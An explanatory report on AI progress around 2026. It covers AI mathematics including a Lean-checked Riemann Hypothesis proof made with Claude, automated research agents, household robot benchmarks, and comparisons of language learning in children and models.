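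That changed within about sixteen months. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may explain a little of the rise, but far from all of it.

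AI systems also began to solve open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first fairly famous case to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release in which Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

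### The Riemann Hypothesis

The best-known open problem in mathematics followed in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is about the zeta function, $\zeta(s) = \sum_{n\ge 1} 1/n^s$, which mathematicians extend from the values of $s$ where this sum is finite to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$. There is an equivalent statement about the primes themselves. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise. The hypothesis is true exactly if

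$$\sum_{n\le X}\Lambda(n) = X + O\!\left(\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2\right),$$

so that this weighted count of primes never strays from $X$ by much more than $\sqrt{X}$.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date for a proof.

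Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can verify each step. A small program called the kernel checks the steps using only basic rules of logic. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the kernel is rigid, old-fashioned software that works nothing like a language model, so one AI isn't approving another's work.

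A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem at the end of the file, but someone still has to make sure that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. People had already written down the exact wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number $s$,

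$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain the Lean language and the Mathlib library declared full confidence in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate programs had compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib and found that they matched. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, had accepted the proof.

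*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is Sutherland's (2026) log of the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumption. One of the five extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but proof-checking software determined the results, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them.

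An error in the logic is therefore very unlikely. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof.

Mathematicians are much further from understanding the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge himself called the code full of garbage. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports, citing the project's notes, that Claude wrote all the code and documentation under human direction, and that no mathematician had read the proof in full. The final argument is only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including a good deal of established mathematics that nobody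 had yet put into Lean.

Several people are now turning the code into ordinary mathematics. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page account with help from three AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) calls it incomplete because several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that two longer versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI and that no independent person had fully reviewed them by the end of November. Nobody had documented a serious error by then. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, requires a qualifying publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

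### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number $N$ of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but $m$ times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ that isn't zero everywhere has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. So $Nm \le D$, which gives

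$$N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

The bound gets stronger as the zeros repeat more often. The difficulty is that repeated zeros can be detected from a polynomial's derivatives, but a whole number has no derivative.

Alpöge says he found two ideas in a simplified problem that could be combined, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. They replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which Alpöge says is the line that would most astonish other mathematicians. According to Root.cz's summary, Rubinstein finds a conflict between divisibility and size at the centre of the argument. As a simple example of such a conflict, a whole number divisible by $2^{20}$ must be either zero or at least about a million in size.

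Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them came from a machine-written summary. This is all the account of one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. But it's fairly specific, and he credits Claude with mathematical ideas as well as routine calculation.

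People had still chosen the problem, written its formal statement, and built Lean and Mathlib. Alpöge supplied the initial direction, and nobody knows how far Claude would have got without it. His timeline covers only six weeks and begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, which was related to Stepanov's method, so another company's AI system may have contributed too.

A human proof may also exist. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of about 940 pages without AI assistance. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it took him more than a decade. thezvi notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has problems. Comparing Claude's six weeks with Masullo's decade isn't a fair measure of learning, because Claude had already been trained on much of the mathematical literature. Claude's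 result shows that a model can acquire the skill without a mathematician's career, but it gives very little evidence about whether Claude got better at mathematics while working on the problem.

### Research without an answer key

In many other fields, no program can check whether research is good. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues described two attempts at such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

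The agents could carry out a project, but completing the engineering wasn't enough to satisfy specialists. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. The original authors had spent months or years on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge the work, but they may also have preferred their own way of answering them. Specialists often disagree about research, and another pair of reviewers might have accepted one of the papers. A human baseline would require other researchers to work on the same two questions and the same authors to judge the results without knowing who produced them.

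In September 2026, OpenAI described its own agents more favourably in *Research acceleration*. It said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

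That detail affects how to interpret a success rate. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks (an invented figure), fewer than 30% of the tasks would be successes without help. An intervention might be as small as answering a question, which is help a human intern would also need, or it might be an experienced researcher noticing that the agent has spent three hours measuring the wrong thing. Both count equally in the total, but only the second suggests a large human lead.

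### Carrying lessons from one project to the next

If good judgement comes from years in a field, an agent that remembers its earlier projects should do later ones better. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a series of small, related machine-learning projects. In each project, an agent receives data and has 30 minutes to write and run code, try different models and submit the one it chooses. One copy of the agent keeps its conversation, files and results from earlier projects, while another starts each project from scratch. Neither copy's weights change.

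The projects come in nine families of three to five each, and involve forecasting electricity use and traffic, making predictions from tables of data, and finding equations that fit noisy measurements. In one artificial family, the data has 150 columns, and in each project the agent must predict something that depends on three of them. The three change every time but always come from the same eight, so an agent that works this out can ignore most of the table in the next project. In one of the equation projects, a previously useful symmetry no longer holds, which tests whether the agent checks it before applying it.

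Qin and colleagues convert every result to a scale from 0 to 100 and score it on data the agent never sees. Besides the first and final solutions, they measure how quickly the agent finds good ones. If $r^*(t)$ is the score of the best solution submitted by time $t$, and $B$ is the time allowed, the search score is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r^*(t)\,dt.$$

$r^*(t)$ is zero until the first working solution. The table shows how many points each agent gained from keeping its experience, averaged over the families and excluding the first project in each.

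| Model | Final score without experience | Gain in first solution | Gain in search score | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 clearly ended up with better ones. A quarter of the way through a project, the best solutions from agents with experience scored 24 points higher on average than those from agents without it. By the deadline, the difference was 1.2 points.

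Most of the gain in search score seems to come from getting started sooner. With experience, Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier. For a solution scoring 70 points, that head start alone adds $70 \times 9.2/30 \approx 21$ points, which would account for Kimi's entire gain. When Qin and colleagues measured from the first working solution and subtracted its score, the gain became negative for every agent, so experience didn't make the agents better at improving a solution once they had one. Reusing a script that already loads the data saves time, but it doesn't show a researcher's judgement.

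The paper suggests that stronger models gained less because they had less room to improve. This may be true of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 started within three points of Sonnet and their final scores barely improved. The results are also noisy. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points, more than Sol's average gain. They ran every other agent only once with experience and once without.

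A second experiment tested the effect of lessons separately from that of leftover files. After each forecasting project, the agent wrote cards stating what it had found, how strong the evidence was and when the lesson applied. A fresh agent then received these cards, cards from an unrelated family of projects, or none. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved three models' first solutions by 2.6 to 5.9 points but slowed their search, and the final scores barely changed or got worse. In one case, a very specific card led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

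On the artificial projects, however, four of the five agents benefited more from experience later in the sequence than at the start, so they did accumulate some useful knowledge. The sequence was also only five half-hour projects long. Few human researchers would develop much judgement in an afternoon, and nobody tested people on these projects.

### Is automatic checking the explanation?

One explanation for these results is that AI does best where a program can check the answer and lags where someone has to judge what matters, a skill people learn through years in a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, concluded from the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as quoted by thezvi.

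A reliable check helps in two ways. In training, it supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs, and it can do so for millions of attempts without an expert having to read them. During the work, it lets a system make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability $q$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

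If $q$ is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts is right is 99.3%. Without a way to recognise the right answer, the system would have to pick an attempt at random, and its chance of being right would still be one in a thousand.

Checking also prevents the accumulated errors that limit freelance projects. One checker counted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and proved statements) in the original Riemann proof and the parts of the library it uses. If each had a 99.999% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be less than one in two million. Lean makes such a proof possible because it rejects a faulty step at once, so the author can repair the step before building on it.

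The experiments by Qin and colleagues show how much depends on the quality of the check. Their agents could measure each solution on a development set, a portion of the data set aside for testing. But they sometimes replaced a sound solution with one that fit the quirks of that portion and did worse on new data. A shop's profit is just as easy to calculate, but it may take months to show whether a decision was good. The explanation therefore works better if it refers to checks that are quick, use few resources and rarely give a bad solution a good score, rather than to any score that can be computed.

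The Riemann proof doesn't fit the second half of the explanation well. A kernel can reject a false step, but it can't identify which of countless true statements leads towards the goal. Mathematicians take years to acquire the ability to choose among them, which they usually call taste or judgement. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude showed some of this ability when it proposed the length of the chain. Practice on problems with checkable answers may therefore teach a model good judgement about intermediate steps that no program can score. It's unclear whether this carries over to other work, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

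There is also little direct evidence for the part about years in a field. Kirgis and colleagues compared agents with the people who had done the original research, not experienced researchers with beginners. Capable newcomers might have had their answers rejected too. The agents may also have lacked ordinary information that a colleague could have given them in an hour, such as what the original researchers had already tried.

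The laboratories' own figures suggest that the human part of AI research is shrinking. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no program can verify who led a project. People still supervise the work, and leading a project doesn't necessarily include deciding that it was worth doing. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat over the same year.

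## Housework by robots

Clearing a dinner table in a stranger's home was harder for AI systems in 2026 than following a proof in number theory, though almost any adult can clear the table and few can follow the proof. A robot has to recognise the objects, including a clear glass on a pale tablecloth and a phone that someone left among the plates and wants to keep. It has to plan, for example by opening the dishwasher before its hands are full. It has to grip a wine glass differently from a serving bowl, and keep its balance while leaning over with a heavy dish. If a fork slides off a plate, the robot has to notice, find the fork, pick it up and carry on.

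Each grip also needs the right force. When two fingers hold an object of mass $m$ by its sides, friction carries the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram glass, that is about 2.9 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.5, but 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and $\mu$ is 0.2. If the fingers press too lightly the glass falls, and if they press too hard a thin one breaks. A camera can't measure $\mu$. People feel the first slight slip in their fingertips and tighten their grip without thinking about it.

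The roboticist Hans Moravec described this reversal of difficulty in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and it is now known as Moravec's paradox. He observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it so thoroughly that we don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so it feels hard because we are bad at it, and there may be less to reproduce in a machine.

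This explanation is a conjecture. Nobody has measured how far evolution has optimised a skill, so nobody can check whether older skills are harder to automate. Recognising faces is a very old skill, yet phones can do it. A rival explanation that doesn't involve evolution is that AI systems are good at mathematics and programming because text is plentiful and software can check answers quickly, and housework has neither advantage.

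### From recordings to motor commands

Many current systems are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model trained on text and images, which can already tell a mug from a bowl, and train it further on recordings of robot movements until it produces motor commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. It receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs the next 30 commands, which cover about a second of movement. Each command consists of 21 numbers for the base, torso, arms and grippers.

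There are usually several good ways to reach for a cup, and a model that averaged them might send the hand into the milk jug between two safe routes. Larchenko and colleagues use a method called flow matching, which lets the model choose one route. If $a$ is a recorded set of commands and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the training program mixes them,

$$x_t = t\varepsilon + (1-t)a,$$

for some $t$ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network $v$ to predict the direction from the commands to the noise by reducing the error $\lVert v(x_t, t, o) - (\varepsilon - a)\rVert^2$, where $o$ is what the robot observes. In use, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in a few steps until it arrives at usable commands. Different noise can lead to different routes, each of which should resemble something a person did.

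The recordings come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer stores the images, joint positions and commands. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated houses, supplies 20,000 such recordings lasting 1,950 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. Text is far more plentiful because people write for their own reasons and put the results online. Washing up leaves no record of joint angles and grip forces, whereas a car can log what its driver does. Each hour of teleoperation requires a robot and an hour of someone's time, and the recorded commands fit that robot's arms and may not suit another's.

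Video is much easier to get, though it contains no motor commands. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to benefit from it in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by starting with a world action model, which predicts both the next camera images and what the robot should do. Their system came second in the 2026 contest, and another world action model came third.

### A hundred simulated chores

The chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and include clearing food from a table into a fridge. A robot with wheels and two arms has to complete each one without human help. A separate measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit for the share of goal conditions the robot meets. Each chore's time limit depends on the average time people took to do it by teleoperation, which was nearly six minutes across all the chores. The table combines the 2025 results from BEHAVIOR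 Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* with the 2026 results that He and colleagues report.

| Entry | Chores | Time limit (multiple of operators' average) | Fully completed | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 2.0 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 1.5 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 1.5 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 third place | 100 | 1.5 | 39.6% | 0.596 |

The 2026 contest kept the 50 chores from 2025 and added 50 new ones. In He and colleagues' own tests, their system completed 43.8% of attempts at the new chores and 38.1% at the old ones. The slightly easier new chores explain little of the rise, because the system's rate on the old chores was still about three times the previous winner's, with less time.

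The contest uses seven houses that are familiar to these robots, and developers get 200 recordings of each chore. The test then rearranges the objects, which is much easier for a robot to handle than a house it has never seen. The recordings also provide only a partial human baseline, because they show how fast the human operators worked but not how often they would succeed on a single attempt within the time limit.

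Unreliability seems to be a large part of the remaining problem. He and colleagues' system averaged 40.9% over three rounds of their own tests. The figure rose to 79.5% when they took the best result for each arrangement of each chore from all their past evaluations. Some of the difference comes from combining versions of the system with different strengths, since choosing the best version for each chore gave 55.2%. But the system evidently could complete many of the chores it usually failed. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, agents tended to succeed every time or fail every time.

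People also did a good deal of the adapting. The basic model completed 21.3% of attempts. Adding a separate set of small weight adjustments for each of 17 groups of chores raised this to 26.9%, and further additions, including settings for individual chores and adjustments for picking, placing, opening and closing, raised it to 40.9%. Engineers decided when to apply these adjustments, whereas a person who learns to open one cupboard can work out when to use that skill on another.

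### Practice with fixed weights

Larchenko and colleagues, who came ninth, also let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot. Astra first practised a chore with its weights unchanged. It saved the scene just before a difficult part, tried it, checked which goals it had met, and returned to the saved scene if it had failed. After several failures, it compared its movements with human recordings. When something worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements. For the test, a fresh copy of Astra received the conversation and notes from the practice session.

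Across 14 chores, Astra had an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's vision-language-action model. The team chose these chores from 27 that Astra had practised, largely because their model was bad at them, so the difference is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the other 86. But the practice did carry over to new arrangements. In the last two days before the deadline, Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts at these, using only its notes.

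*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with six chores from the 2025 contest. After 128 practice episodes per chore, the agents averaged 46.5% of the available credit, with scores ranging from 9% on one chore to 100% on another.

Practice of this kind would be hard to arrange in a real kitchen, where nobody can restore a dropped glass and try again. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time, and the simulation paused while it was thinking. A typical attempt took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars. In *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated test of robot hands, GPT-6 failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks: inserting a peg, hammering a nail and connecting a charger. All 30 attempts ended when the model had used up its allowance of calls, so the test doesn't show whether it would have succeeded with more.

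*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether practice at simple chores helps with longer ones that combine them. It has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced ones, such as tidying a room by shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp. An agent sees a picture from a household simulator, picks the next action from a list, and then sees the picture for the resulting state. Because the agent controls neither a physical robot nor a simulated hand, the benchmark tests planning but not grasping, force or balance.

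The researchers tried two models in four harnesses each. For every advanced task, an agent could first practise on two related basic tasks.

| Condition | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks, no practice | 51.5% | 43–59% |
| Advanced tasks, no practice | 7.9% | 3–12% |
| Advanced tasks, full record of practice in context | 34.8% | 16–52% |
| Advanced tasks, written summary of practice | 30.3% | 22–38% |

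In a follow-up with one model in two harnesses, practising on a single basic task raised success on the advanced tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%. Agents that practised on up to six tasks showed no consistent further gain.

One likely reason is that much of what the agents learned was how the simulator works. To pick up a cup, an agent must walk to it, look at it and lift it, and an agent new to the simulator may try to skip a step. With practice, the share of agents' chosen actions that were impossible fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. Wasted moves matter because an agent has only three to spare on a task that needs twelve. One example could teach most of these rules, and a second would add little. Giving unpractised agents a page of written rules would show how much of the gain remains once they know them. Any remaining gain would be better evidence that agents can combine skills from different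 chores.

### Robots in real rooms

In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics tested a physical robot on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials of each task. The tasks included putting things away, preparing food and using tools. The researchers' model succeeded in 139 of 240 trials (57.9%), compared with 64 (26.7%) for $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. Five settings are too few to show how well either model would do in an unfamiliar home. Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that $\pi_{0.5}$ could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but its low score here suggests it was far from dependable at other tasks.

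The robot also made pour-over coffee in about four minutes, not much longer than a person needs. After it mishandled the paper filter, the model's own retries succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at another. Adding a component that took the recent failure into account raised these figures to 94 and 82. The unaided model apparently tended to repeat movements that had just failed, whereas a person who has dropped a filter will approach it differently the second time.

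There is much less evidence for a household robot on sale to the public. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, costs $20,000. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at the company's headquarters in October 2025, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. The test therefore did not measure how often NEO succeeds on its own. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test, apparently the same one, in which NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It almost fell over while closing a dishwasher.

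1X planned for NEO to do basic chores alone and to let customers schedule sessions in which an employee operates it remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds without such help. The sessions also give 1X recordings from real and varied homes, which robot developers lack. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. This is a company's forecast about its own product, and a demonstration at its headquarters couldn't have tested it. An independent trial could test it by putting NEO in a few dozen homes with a fixed list of chores and counting every minute of remote control.

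### Missing data or missing touch

Many roboticists think robots mainly lack experience, and that enough recordings of movement would help them learn to move the way internet text helped AI learn language. Others emphasize the limits of robots' bodies. Most robot hands have a much weaker sense of touch than human hands, and a person with numb fingers struggles to button a coat even in good light.

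The simulated contest favours the first explanation, at least for simulated robots. People completed all 100 chores by operating the same robot body, so that body can do the work. However, the operators may have had a better view of the scene than the robot's cameras provide, and a simulator simplifies contact between fingers and objects. The coffee experiment is stronger evidence because it involved real objects. With the same hands, the robot became much better at recovering from a failure once its software took that failure into account.

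The amount of data may matter less than what it contains. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts, and that the human recordings included almost no recoveries, because skilled operators rarely drop things. When they added examples of recovery, one specialised model's success rate at turning on a radio rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On setting up a coffee station, the Q-score rose from 0.267 to 0.367 with 70 examples, but a difference that size could easily have been due to chance.

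Better use of existing recordings matters too. Success on the 50 older chores roughly tripled in a year, with the same robot body and the same human recordings of those chores. The newer systems also learned from the 50 added chores, and He and colleagues' system learned from video and from successful attempts by another team's robot.

Hardware clearly limits physical robots. A person was controlling NEO when it took more than a minute to bring the bottle, so a lack of robot training can't explain the delay. Some of the delay may come from the headset and controls rather than the robot's hands. But adding touch hasn't been enough to solve the problem. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy.

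The two explanations are also hard to separate because a new sensor starts without data. Written text and ordinary video contain no touch readings, so a company that improves its robot's fingers has to make new recordings before a model can learn to use the improved fingers.

One way to separate them would be to give the same unfamiliar table to a person using their own hands, to a trained operator working through the robot, and to the robot's own model. The operator should get only the images and touch signals that the model gets. The total gap is then

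$$s_{\text{hands}} - s_{\text{model}} = (s_{\text{hands}} - s_{\text{operator}}) + (s_{\text{operator}} - s_{\text{model}}),$$

where each $s$ is a success rate. The first bracket is the cost of the robot's body and controls, and the second is what the model has failed to learn. If an operator could clear 95% of tables and the model 50%, better hands would not be the first thing to work on.

Developers could also test whether robots are limited by a lack of touch or a lack of experience. They could record thousands of chores with a robot that has touch sensors, then train one model with the touch readings and another without them, using progressively more recordings. If the model without touch stopped improving while the other continued, missing touch would be the limit. If both kept improving at the same rate, the robots would mainly need more experience.

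## First language, driving and chess: how much experience a skill takes

The shortage of robot recordings would matter less if a robot learned as much from each one as a person learns from each attempt. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and it is easy to confuse with final skill. If two sisters play a sonata equally well, but one practised for 50 hours and the other for 100, the first learned twice as efficiently.

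To compare a machine with a person, pick a level of skill $s$ and divide the experience the machine needed to reach it by the experience the person needed:

$$R(s) = \frac{n_{\text{machine}}(s)}{n_{\text{person}}(s)}.$$

The ratio can vary a lot with the level of skill. It also leaves out what each learner knew before starting, which Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to include.

### Words heard and words read

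Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million over 13 years, according to an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher figure of about 50 million words by age five, which would make 130 million by 13 at the same rate.

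Companies rarely publish how much text goes into their best models, but Wilcox (2025) notes that many contemporary systems train on trillions of words. Even a single trillion would be

$$\frac{10^{12}}{91 \times 10^{6}} \approx 11{,}000$$

times what a child at the top of Gilkerson's range has heard by 13. The ratio is about 38,000 at the bottom of the range and 7,700 with the higher estimate, so the uncertainty about children makes little difference. At 7 million words a year, a person would need 143,000 years to hear a trillion.

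These ratios don't show that a model needs thousands of times as many words as a child to learn a language. The model's training text also teaches it chemistry, case law, several programming languages and dozens of other human languages, none of which a 13-year-old has mastered. A fairer comparison would give a model only as many words as a child hears and test what it knows about the language.

### A contest with child-sized training text

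Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has done this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. They may use the organisers' collection of children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and transcribed speech to children, or assemble their own. They may train on the text repeatedly, but the total, counting repeats, can't exceed ten times the word limit. That is still generous, because a child hears most sentences only once. Entrants may also use a larger model as a teacher, but the words it supplies count towards the limit, and they may not use its probabilities for the next word.

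The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compare the best results with those of 20 paid adults.

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
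|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | Not measured | About 90% |
| The 20 adults' combined judgements | Not measured | 96% |

Children reach adult-like syntax by about five, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, so comparing the models with adults isn't especially harsh. The gap between GPT-BERT and an individual adult is only four points, but it grows when a test concentrates on constructions that children rarely hear. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on one such test, and similar models did little better than chance at forming questions, even when trained on 50 million words.

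More text might not close the remaining gap on BLiMP. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the small models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on far more text. Either the easier grammar takes few words to learn, or comparing probabilities is a poor way to measure knowledge of grammar. On broader tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the small models did worse than both Llama and people.

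The small models were especially weak at everyday knowledge and at learning from examples in a prompt, known as in-context learning. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score on a test of everyday knowledge in the 100-million-word contest was 59.5%, and guessing would score about 50%. The models also couldn't reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal circuits for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so a model apparently needs far more language than a child hears before it can learn quickly from what it reads. Agents with fixed weights depend on this ability to learn a job or a game.

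### What the best entries did

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns both to predict the next word from the words before it, as ordinary language models do, and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so it can learn more from each sentence. In the 2025 contest with 10 million words, one winner more often blanked out the words its model predicted worst, so that training spent less effort on easy ones.

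Entrants often tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before harder text, but this didn't consistently help. Choosing text based on the model's own uncertainty or predictions worked better. Speech addressed to children also had no clear advantage over encyclopaedia articles. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of either. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways, since a child could hardly learn to talk from an encyclopaedia.

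Progress has been uneven. In the 2025 contest with 100 million words, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' retrained version of the previous winner scored 63.0. With 10 million words, a new entry won by one point.

The organisers of the 2026 contest added a track in which one model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led this track when it was submitted. The model averaged 50.2 on the public tasks, compared with 38.9 for the organisers' baseline. The largest improvement, 6.3 points, came from joining short fragments of text, such as the single word "Right", into passages of about 512 words. Another 2.7 points came from using a larger language model to remove fillers and repetition from the passages and translate them, so that the small model could read the same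 paragraph in all three languages.

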